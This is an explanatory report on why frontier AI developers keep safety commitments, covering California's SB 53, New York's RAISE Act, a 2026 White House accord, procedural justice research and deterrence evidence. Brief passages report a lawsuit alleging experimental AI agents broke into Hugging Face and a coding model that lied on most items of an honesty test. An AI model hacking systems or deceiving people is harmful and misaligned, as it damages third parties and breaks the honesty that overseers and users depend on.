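# Do AI developers keep safety rules because they accept them or because they are enforced?

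## The question, the terms and the rules AI developers are under

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made many public promises about safety, such as to test models for dangerous capabilities and guard them against theft. Nobody could compel them to keep most of these promises. Since 2025 California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish. A company might keep either kind of rule because its leaders think the rule-maker has a right to be obeyed, because they fear inspection and penalty, or because their competitors are keeping it too.

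On September 29, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

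On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord's single page of terms states no consequences for a company that ignores them. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) addresses this gap. On auditing, though, the accord demands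 more than SB 53. Its signatories accepted that an outside auditor should assess whether their controls work, while SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken, while a mandated rule is a duty set by law or regulation, with an authority that can act on a breach. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still be sued under more general laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The suit rests on general law about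 unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per proven violation from each defendant, as well as court orders and the surrender of profits. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, breaking a safety assurance could cost a company money even where no AI statute penalises it.

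### The terms

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever the motive. A developer that must publish its test results complies by publishing them, whether out of conviction or because its lawyers insisted.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those under a rule, that its maker is entitled to be obeyed. This is separate from whether the rule is justified, which depends on whether there are good enough reasons for it. An executive might find every clause of SB 53 sensible and still believe that a single state has no right to set AI policy, while another might accept the legislature's authority but think the clauses pointless. Because the aim here is to explain conduct, this section focuses on what people believe about a rule, since its merits affect what a company does only through what people there think of them. A company has no beliefs apart from those of its people, and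 its safety staff, chief executive and investors may disagree, so an interview with one executive is weak evidence of what "the company" accepts.

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process by which rules are made and applied, as distinct from the outcome. It was at issue in 2026, when an executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models that the White House did not publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to the president on September 9 asking him to release the framework and make its development transparent. Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Someone could raise these objections while agreeing with the framework's content. The objections also bear on process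 control, which is researchers' term for the part of procedural justice that involves having a say that can influence the decision. The White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, so those companies at least had an opportunity for a say, though being shown a document is weaker than being able to change it.

Enforcement means detecting breaches and imposing a cost for them. Deterrence is compliance that results from fear of detection and penalty. An authority can enforce without deterring, if companies treat its fines as a business expense, and a statute can deter for years before anyone brings a case under it. Suppose a company cares only about the fine. It will keep a rule when the cost of keeping it, *c*, is lower than the probability of a penalty, *p*, multiplied by the size of the penalty, *F*:

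*c* < *p* × *F*

Under SB 53, *F* is at most $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, the fine would deter such a company only from breaches worth less than that. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher compares that maximum with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. That is roughly $55 million a day. The comparison is crude, since one course of conduct may involve many violations and a lawsuit also brings bad press and court orders. But it suggests that if SB 53 deters large developers, the fine is probably not the main reason.

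### Why "accepted or enforced" is too simple

A developer may keep safety rules both because it accepts them and because they are enforced. According to Gallagher, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It can also be penalized under that law. If Anthropic follows the framework it published for SB 53, its conduct alone will not show whether it does so because it agrees with the rules, because it wants to avoid penalties, or both.

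The two explanations also don't cover every case, because a company may keep a rule that requires no sacrifice. The California legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, so the duty to publish one required little new of them. Conditional rules can require no sacrifice for even longer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it wrote for itself, originally committed the company to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Until a model reached those capabilities, Anthropic could keep that commitment without doing anything.

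A company facing competition may also practise contingent compliance, which means keeping a rule on condition that others keep it or are made to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave this kind of reason for loosening the policy in 2026, saying the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies may also keep voluntary rules because of regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose rules if voluntary ones fail. The signatories of the 2026 accord acknowledged in its text that its measures might eventually become law. Self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes and polices its own rules, is therefore hard to classify, because it can look like free acceptance even when fear of legislation is much of the motive.

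A rule may appear to work only because the companies that sign it would have behaved well anyway, which is called a selection effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommended that signatories report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without it.

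### The main arrangements up to December 2026

- **July 2023 to July 2024, White House commitments.** Sixteen companies in three rounds made eight promises to the Biden administration, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.
- **From 2023, company safety frameworks.** Developers began publishing policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.
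- **2024, Seoul commitments.** At the AI Seoul Summit the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain such frameworks and adhere to them.
- **July 2025, EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI.** Companies choose whether to sign this code, which offers them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act and holds them to duties much like those in the two state laws below.
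- **September 29, 2025, California's SB 53.** The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarised the act on its signing, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.
- **December 19, 2025, New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed this law, approved its final form on March 27, 2026, and so made it a violation from January 1, 2027 for a large developer to depart from its own framework, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
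- **September 29, 2026, White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

Enforcement of these rules is still being set up. On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). At the signing of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but he named no members.

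### Four ways a rule can fail

In an open breach, a developer doesn't do what the wording of a rule requires. For example, xAI set itself a deadline for the framework it owed under the Seoul commitments. Gallagher reports that it published a reasonably complete version six months late.

In convenient reinterpretation, a developer keeps a rule's wording but reads it as covering less. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reads the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, for a model with that classification. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Two outside commentators,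 Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has broken a rule or reinterpreted it. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher treats this as ignoring the rule. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. If one accepts that argument, whether xAI broke the rule depends on how the rule is interpreted.

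A developer revises a rule when it changes the rule's text. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the commitment to pause. SB 53 lets a developer change the framework it files under the law if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some revisions are improvements, since a developer that finds that one of its tests is useless should replace it. A revision is a failure of the rule when it removes a constraint because that constraint has begun to restrict what the developer does.

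Refusal or exit means that a developer never takes on the rule, or leaves it. xAI is not among the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024, so Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories, have no score for it. Microsoft and Amazon signed the commitments in 2023 but are missing from the 2026 accord, and a list of signatories alone does not show whether they declined or were never asked.

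Counting breaches misses cases where a developer revises a rule, refuses it or withdraws from it. A breach is a mismatch between a developer's conduct and the rule that binds it at the time, so there is no breach if the developer changes the rule first or has no rule to break. Suppose three developers each release the same dangerous model. One had promised to pause, one had deleted that promise a week earlier, and one had never made it. Only the first, which left its promise in place, is counted as being in breach. It would be fairer to hold every developer to the text it had published on some fixed earlier date, and to keep those that never signed in the comparison.

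### What would count as evidence

Most compliance is not evidence of motive, because when a rule requires no sacrifice, developers will behave alike whether they accept it, fear the regulator or have forgotten the rule exists. The informative cases are those in which a developer gave something up to keep the rule, such as a release date or a large customer. To pass this test of costly compliance, a developer must have had the rule in place before keeping it required a sacrifice, and must have had a real option of doing the more profitable thing. A delay caused by an unfinished product does not qualify, even if the company later describes it as caution.

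The strongest evidence of acceptance would be a developer keeping a burdensome rule when nobody was likely to discover a breach and its rivals did not face the same restriction. The developer should also have recorded its belief in the rule-maker's authority beforehand, since people tend to find reasons for what they have already done. Even then, it might have kept the rule because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

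If developers keep safety rules because they are enforced, their conduct should change when the chance of detection or the size of the penalty changes and the rule stays the same. SB 53 nearly provided a test of this on January 1, 2026, when it made following a published framework a legal duty. But Gallagher reports that Anthropic had just published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law, so for Anthropic the text of the rule changed along with the penalty.

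Under contingent compliance, a developer keeps a rule while its rivals do and drops it after they stop. Kaplan's remark fits this pattern, but a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for any reason could say the same, so the dates when companies stopped following the rule are better evidence than the explanations they give. Researchers can detect the selection effect by comparing a company's behavior before and after it signed, or by comparing the company with a similar one that did not sign.

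All of these tests are harder to apply because the developer usually decides whether a rule now requires it to act against its interests, since it runs the evaluations that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. If a developer's record contains no cases where a rule required it to act against its interests, that could mean that no model reached the threshold or that someone measured too leniently. People outside the company see only the published conclusion and will often be unable to tell which.

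## Whether fair treatment and perceived legitimacy make companies comply

People keep many laws even when no officer is nearby and punishment is unlikely. According to procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler did much to develop, they do so because authorities who treat them fairly come to seem deserving of obedience. Most of the evidence concerns citizens dealing with police and courts. Researchers have tested the theory on companies far less often, and two such tests, one in Australian nursing homes and one among American environmental managers, gave it only limited support.

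### From fair process to obedience

Tyler argues that when an authority makes or applies its rules through a process that people experience as fair, they come to believe that the authority is legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience. They then feel obliged to obey, and so comply even when breaking the rule would benefit them and nobody would find out. In a lecture, *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* (2009), Tyler called this voluntary deference and contrasted it with compliance that depends on a credible threat. He noted that people who obey a judge in the courtroom often stop once they leave, and that police officers sometimes have to return to the same problem several times.

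Agreement with a rule is a separate motive from legitimacy, since people who think speeding is wrong would drive slowly even without a law. Tyler cites the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, who described legitimacy as "authorization": a person lets the authority decide what is appropriate and stops judging each instruction separately. This helps whoever makes the rules, whether the rules are good or bad. Some researchers define legitimacy more broadly. *On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority* also includes a belief that the institution is just and moral. In data from a randomized policing trial, both a sense of duty to obey and this moral belief predicted compliance.

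Tyler argues that punishment has a small effect on compliance and takes a lot of resources, because authorities have to watch people who are trying to hide. In his own research, belief in the law's legitimacy and moral agreement with its content each predicted compliance better than people's estimates of their risk of punishment. He also points to tax experiments from the 1960s in which appeals to values increased compliance more than threats of punishment did.

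What makes a process fair is partly a matter of definition. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, drew on Tyler and an earlier psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, for a list of six facets:

- *Consistency*: the authority treats similar people, or similar businesses, alike.
- *Accuracy*: it does what is necessary to get the decision right.
- *Correctability*: someone else can hear a complaint about unfair treatment.
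- *Control*: those affected can put their case, which is process control, and can influence the result, which is decision control. Other researchers call this facet voice.
- *Impartiality*: the people deciding are free of bias.
- *Ethicality*: they respect the rights of those they deal with.

None of the six requires the authority to decide in someone's favor, so a company could lose every argument with a regulator and still think the process fair.

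### Whether fairness causes compliance

Much of the evidence for Tyler's chain comes from surveys that ask people how fairly the police behave, how legitimate they are and how far the respondents themselves obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, accepted that people who see the police as fair also consistently see them as more legitimate, and that, with a few exceptions, people who see the police as legitimate comply more. But they argued that nobody had shown that a policy which made officers behave more fairly would cause citizens to obey the law more. The pattern could also arise because people's conduct shapes their opinion of the police. Someone who rarely breaks the law will mostly have pleasant encounters with officers, while someone who has been arrested several times may resent the police as a result.

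Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough to go ahead with police reform, according to the summary in *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017). In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer work and largely kept their earlier view. They found encouraging signs that training changed officers' attitudes. They remained skeptical that fair treatment would reduce serious crimes against people and property, but defended it for its own sake.

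In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, half to officers who had taken a 40-hour course in procedural justice and half to officers who had received only a half-day briefing on patrol tactics. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and rated the trained officers as fairer and less often disrespectful. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets fell by 14 percent relative to the others over the nine-month experiment.

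If Tyler is right, residents of those streets should have come to see the police as more legitimate, and crime should have fallen as a result. But in surveys, residents of the two sets of streets barely differed in how legitimate, or even how fair, they thought the police were, although those on the trained officers' streets were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their findings did not support Tyler's chain, which they call the process model. The trial was an imperfect test of that model because trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of the police time on their streets, so residents kept meeting untrained ones. The fall in crime is also uncertain, because residents' calls to report crimes did not fall significantly.

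A systematic review of police training, summarized in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, also leaves the legitimacy step in doubt. Across eight evaluations, people who dealt with officers in the procedural justice condition had 62 percent higher odds of reporting compliance and cooperation. Across seven evaluations, they had 58 percent higher odds of perceiving the police as legitimate, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Because the two estimates are almost the same size, the review is weak evidence both for and against the legitimacy step.

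People may also resist an authority because they think the rule itself is wrong. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, asked 528 people to read about a man whom the police fined $1,000 for a peaceful protest with a megaphone. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty. The first group rated the police as less legitimate (3.15 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale) and said they would be less willing to comply with them in future. A later experiment also varied the authority's reputation for procedural justice, but only moral agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey. Reading a sentence about an authority's reputation is very different from living under that authority, and participants only stated their intentions. Still,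 the experiments suggest that a fair hearing may do little to win over an executive who is convinced that a safety rule does harm.

### Why a company is a harder case than a person

When a citizen deals with a police officer, the citizen experiences the treatment, forms a belief about the officer's authority and decides whether to obey. In a company, this may involve three people. A compliance manager meets the regulator, the chief executive decides what to spend on the rule, and an engineer carries it out or doesn't. Fair treatment of the compliance manager affects the company's conduct only if her opinion reaches the others and they act on it. Any of the three may also leave. Of the 341 nursing homes that inspectors visited twice in Makkai and Braithwaite's study, 103 had changed their chief executive between the visits.

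A company that resents a fine can also pass the burden on to others, and it has more people to pass it to than an individual does. The director of an American nursing home association told the researchers that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will cut spending on meat and eggs rather than pay it out of profits, and will blame the regulator for what the patients go without.

Employees are an intermediate case between citizens and companies, because they live under an organization's rules but do not run it. Tyler and the management researcher Steven Blader surveyed employees in two studies, which they describe in an article for NYU Stern, New York University's business school. They compared two explanations for why employees follow rules. The first was values, meaning whether employees thought that those in charge were entitled to control the rules and whether the company's values matched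 their own. The second, which Tyler and Blader called command and control, was whether employees expected someone to notice their conduct and how much a penalty or reward would matter to them.

The earlier study covered 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average. Blader and Tyler asked them how often they followed policies and also how often they did so when "no one will know whether you did or not", a direct question about voluntary deference. Values explained the answers better than command and control did. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence* gives the numbers for the later study, which covered 4,430 employees across the United States and 831 of their supervisors. In that study, whether employees expected rule-breaking to be detected also mattered for every kind of rule-following. Values still influenced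 deference and deliberate rule-breaking more than command and control did, but command and control had more influence than values on ordinary compliance, as employees reported it.

That exception fits Tyler's theory quite well, since supervision should matter most for conduct that supervisors can see, and values for conduct that they can't. The measures are less convincing. One of the statements used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and anyone who agrees with that will probably also report obeying their supervisor. Blader and Tyler repeated their analysis with supervisors' ratings of the employees, and concluded from the two studies together that values generally had the stronger influence. Using supervisors' ratings addresses the problem of employees overrating themselves, but supervisors can hardly rate what employees do when no one will know.

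The larger limitation is that the studies concern employees, while companies usually break promises because of their leaders' decisions. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) set aside misconduct by leaders and assumed that they want their company's rules followed. He thought his arguments would also apply to leaders and the laws that govern them, but surveys of bank staff cannot show that.

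### Australian nursing homes

Makkai and Braithwaite described their study as the first quantitative test of how procedural justice affects corporate compliance. Inspectors measured compliance in their study, whereas most of the survey research relies on self-reports from the people under the rules.

In 1987 the Australian government began taking over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. It replaced rules about what a home must have with 31 standards for what residents should experience, including standards for health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in a home. They rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, and then discussed the ratings with the staff. A home's compliance score was the number of standards it met, from 0 to 31. When independent inspectors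 rated the same 50 homes, the correlations between their scores ranged from .93 to .96.

Inspectors visited 410 homes over two years and returned to 341 of them, mostly after 18 to 20 months. After the second visit, the researchers sent a questionnaire to the directors still in post, and 83 percent replied. Directors had a good opinion of the inspectors, with 84 percent agreeing that the teams had shown no bias against them and 71 percent that the teams had taken notice of what they said. About half neither agreed nor disagreed that it was easy to get a complaint heard, probably because hardly anyone had ever lodged one.

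Fairness was strongly related to directors' satisfaction with the system, which correlated at .54 with a composite measure of every facet of fairness except accuracy. Satisfaction had little relation to the home's own results, correlating at .01 with its score at the first inspection and .15 with its score at the second. These findings fit what Tyler's theory would predict about attitudes, but they don't show that attitudes affect conduct.

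To find out whether they did, Makkai and Braithwaite tried to predict each home's second score while holding its first score constant, so that what remained was improvement or decline. They compared fairness with two rivals. For deterrence, they took five sanctions, from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding or of the home's license. For each sanction they multiplied the director's estimate of the chance of detection, *D*, by the chance that the sanction would follow, *P*, and by how severe it would be, *S*, and added the results:

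*D* × *P*₁ × *S*₁ + *D* × *P*₂ × *S*₂ + … + *D* × *P*₅ × *S*₅

The other rival explanation was praise. Inspectors reported how often they used eight kinds of encouragement, such as telling a home that they thought it had caring values.

| Predictor | Change in standards met per point on its scale | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite fairness | 0.15 | 0.20 | No |
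| Perceived deterrence | 0.01 | 0.02 | No |
| Inspectors' praise | 0.62 | 0.19 | Yes |

These estimates rest on 192 homes. Fairness was measured on a scale from 0 to 10. On the central estimate, a home whose director rated the process four points fairer than another director did would improve by 0.6 of a standard more. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference is wide, from about one standard worse to about two standards better. Makkai and Braithwaite found no general effect of fairness, but they could have missed a moderate one.

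When the facets were entered separately, only control predicted improvement. Homes whose directors felt they had influenced the inspection did better the next time, even after allowing for praise and deterrence. But the measure of control combined process control (whether directors said inspectors had let them put their view and had listened to it) with decision control (whether directors said their view had affected the final ratings). The study therefore can't show whether being heard is enough or whether a company needs to change the result.

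There are other reasons to be cautious about this finding. With six facets tested, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck could be as high as one in four, although the researchers had expected control to be the important one. Directors answered the questions about control after receiving their second report, and a director whose home had just done well may remember the inspectors as good listeners. Makkai and Braithwaite also raise the possibility that directors with more influence talked inspectors into better ratings. They think the close agreement between independent inspectors counts against this, and they call for experiments to settle which way the causation runs.

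The result for praise is easier to trust in one respect, because it came from the inspectors' accounts of their usual practice rather than the directors' opinions. One standard deviation more praise went with roughly one and a half more standards met. But praise is not among the six facets, and an inspector can be fair without giving any.

Nursing homes were in some ways a favorable setting for Tyler's theory, because they were small and the director who met the inspectors also ran the home. But few directors thought that the inspectors were biased or had failed to respect their rights, which limited how much these perceptions could explain about compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite note that such perceptions might matter more in an industry where companies are at odds with their regulator.

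### American environmental managers

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, asked managers what they would do in hypothetical situations. In the winter of 2008–09 they wrote to 7,292 people whom a marketing database listed as having environmental responsibilities in American organizations. They received responses from 717 people, about 12 percent of those whose letters arrived. They asked each respondent to read three short scenarios and obtained 1,465 usable answers.

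Three scenarios described an offense: ignoring a compliance order from an environmental agency, ignoring the labeling rules for hazardous waste, and releasing a toxic substance into a waterway at levels far above the permitted limit. Two described a manager who did more than the law demanded, by cutting pollution to 40 percent below the required level or by tightening security around toxic chemicals. The researchers varied other details at random, such as whether the firm's profits were falling and whether a supervisor had asked for the action. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to act as the manager did, on a scale from 0 to 10. In 38 percent of the answers about offenses, they reported at least some chance that they would do the same.

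The researchers compared these answers with respondents' views on legitimacy and procedural justice, and found few connections. Respondents were less willing to ignore the compliance order if they thought people should comply with a law even when it conflicts with their own sense of right, if they would comply as long as there was no such conflict, or if they believed the government should leave people alone unless they have done something blameworthy. None of these views predicted willingness to mislabel waste or release toxins. For the actions that went beyond the law, believing that regulators should let people defend themselves predicted willingness to tighten security, but no view on legitimacy or procedural justice predicted willingness to cut pollution.

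The analysis of the five scenarios contains 38 estimates for legitimacy and procedural justice. Four are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about two. The results for the compliance order are probably more than chance, since three of the four significant estimates concern it and two of those pass a stricter test. But each scenario had only about 200 complete answers for a model with about 30 variables, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting the results for individual offense scenarios.

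Rorie and colleagues attribute the pattern to contact with officials. A company that has received an order is already dealing with an official, and tighter security would involve consulting outside agencies, whereas a company can mislabel waste without ever speaking to a regulator. They conclude that fairness and legitimacy influence managers mainly when they deal directly with officials, and they take this as support for regulators who combine persuasion with penalties. The result for the compliance order has a simpler explanation. Ignoring an order is disobedience, so a person who says that people should obey laws they dislike has already more or less said whether they would comply.

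A more important limitation for Tyler's theory is that the study measured what respondents valued, not how a regulator had treated them. Agreement that people should have a chance to defend their behavior averaged 8.6 out of 10, but this shows only that nearly everyone likes the idea of a fair hearing, while Tyler's theory starts with the experience of one. The results are therefore weak evidence against his theory. Even supportive results would have been weak evidence, because respondents reported what they intended to do in imaginary companies.

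A supervisor's request had a more consistent effect in the study. It made respondents more willing to commit two of the three offenses and to take both of the actions that went beyond the law. Formal sanctions had little effect. Respondents who expected severe penalties were less willing to release toxins, but respondents were more willing to ignore the compliance order when the company in the scenario had fired someone for similar conduct.

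### Rules that companies write for themselves

A frontier developer's leaders have complete control over its safety framework, since they write it, apply it and can amend it. Control was the facet that predicted improvement in the nursing homes, but this does not necessarily mean that companies will keep their own rules better than anyone else's. In Tyler's theory, having a say matters because it reconciles people to a decision that someone else makes and that they may dislike. Leaders who make the decision themselves have nobody to defer to, and their right to write the rule includes the right to change it.

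Agreement with a rule's content can lead company leaders to keep a safety rule they wrote themselves. *The People versus Behavioral Science* (2026) calls this substantive legitimacy and distinguishes it from procedural legitimacy, which depends on how an authority adopted and applied the rule. It also describes a general sense of duty to obey the law, which can keep people compliant when they disagree with a particular law. That duty does not cover voluntary commitments, because they are not law. Leaders may feel bound by a public promise, but that is a different motive from the one Tyler studied. On his theory, they should keep a self-written rule for as long as they agree with it. Once they stop agreeing, they should be more likely to amend it than to break it openly. They have the most reason to reconsider when the rule begins to work against their interests.

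The developer's employees are following a rule someone else set, so Tyler and Blader's findings apply more directly to them. The findings suggest that an engineer who thinks leadership is entitled to set policy, and who shares the company's values, will run a required safety test properly even if nobody would notice a shortcut. But if leaders decide to drop the test, employees who defer to their authority will tend to accept that too, as the effect of a supervisor's request in Rorie and colleagues' scenarios suggests. Employees who followed the framework because they believed in its content would have more reason to object.

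A law such as SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework, adds an outside authority but leaves the company in control of the content. Tyler's theory supports that combination, provided that the company's leaders accept the state's right to impose the duty. But in his theory, perceived legitimacy starts with experience of how an authority behaves, and a developer that publishes a document and gets no response has had very little such experience. The signs of an effect in companies came mostly from direct dealings with officials, among directors who felt that inspectors had listened to them and managers who were deciding whether to ignore an order. If AI developers are similar, perceived legitimacy will matter most when an official asks a developer for something specific and least in internal decisions that no official sees, where voluntary deference would be most useful.

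## What inspections and penalties do to corporate behaviour

A company whose leaders feel no duty to obey a regulator may still follow the regulator's rules because breaking them would cost too much. The simple condition for deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment, is *p* × *F* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of a penalty, *F* is its size, and *c* is what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

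Suppose a developer could release a model a week early by skipping a test that its framework requires, and its lawyers put the chance of a penalty under SB 53 at 10 percent. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $100,000. Gallagher's figure for Anthropic's revenue comes to about $385 million a week. Most of that would come in without the early release, because most customers would keep paying for the older models. But if the extra week added even 1 percent of a week's revenue to profit, the company would gain $3.85 million, more than 38 times the expected fine. The release would have to involve 39 separate violations, each with the same 10 percent chance of the maximum fine, before the expected fines exceeded that gain.

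### Costs beyond the fine

Fines are often a small part of what enforcement costs a company. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) gives US Environmental Protection Agency figures for the 2011 fiscal year. Companies paid $168 million in fines, and enforcement actions required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, over a hundred times as much. A court order that kept an AI model off the market for a month could likewise cost its developer far more than $1 million.

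California's suit against OpenAI also asks for the surrender of profits. On its own, that remedy is a weak deterrent if detection is unlikely, because a company with a one-in-ten chance of having to hand over its gain still keeps nine-tenths of it on average.

Courts can also punish individuals. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) describes a vice president of a Denver electroplating company who was sentenced to 12 months in jail for letting metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years. An executive can't pass a jail term on to shareholders, so the prospect of one may deter a violation even when the company could easily afford the fine.

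Customers, staff and investors may react to a breach even if no authority does. With *O* for the cost of court orders, *L* for personal liability, *q* for the probability that the breach becomes public and *R* for the damage to the company's reputation, including lost customers, the condition becomes:

*p* × (*F* + *O* + *L*) + *q* × *R* > *c*

If there were an even chance of the public finding out about the early release in the example, reputational damage of just over $7.5 million would be enough to deter the company, leaving aside court orders and personal liability. That is less than 0.04 percent of a year's revenue, so reputation could plausibly deter the company where the fine can't, but only if customers mind. Thornton and colleagues note that many corporate officials speak of a "social license", meaning public expectations that activists, journalists, local politicians and sometimes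 customers enforce. People who live near a chemical plant can often tell when something has gone wrong there, but hardly any of a developer's customers could notice a skipped test, and some would be glad to get the model early.

### How one fine affects other companies

Deterrence depends on how likely a company thinks it is to be penalised, which it has to guess from what regulators do. Regulators can change course quickly. Ayres and Braithwaite recount in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that by 1982 the EPA's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had dropped to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. After a backlash, enforcement in 1984 was 30 percent above the 1977 level.

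*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines how companies learn from penalties on others. It uses records on two common kinds of water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their own discharges every month, and regulators inspected each mill about once a year. The records contain 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

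Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all mills in the same state. They detected no significant additional effect on the fined mill. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27 percent, but this was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

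The fines themselves do not easily explain this response. They average about $2,700 per recorded violation, which can't have worried a large paper mill much. Either a fine led mills to expect many more fines, or mills feared other consequences of being fined, such as bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator.

The estimate has weaknesses. It rests on only 24 fines, and the two-thirds reduction was from an already low rate, with about 2 percent of mills in violation in an average month. Regulators also tend to act after a bad spell, when violations might have declined anyway. However, unexplained bad spells faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. The mills could have responded to fines by reporting less honestly, but Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between months with an inspector present and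 months without one, and employees who deliberately misreported risked jail.

If AI developers respond as the mills did, California's first penalty under SB 53 could influence every developer the law covers, even if the sum is small. But the mills had numerical discharge limits. Developers can more easily argue that a rival was penalised because of the wording of its own framework, and that the penalty is therefore irrelevant to theirs.

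Other environmental research also supports deterrence. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the empirical studies, most of them about the EPA and American state agencies. It concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations, both at the targeted company and at others. It also found significant reductions in emissions, which matters because a company can sometimes avoid violations by improving its paperwork.

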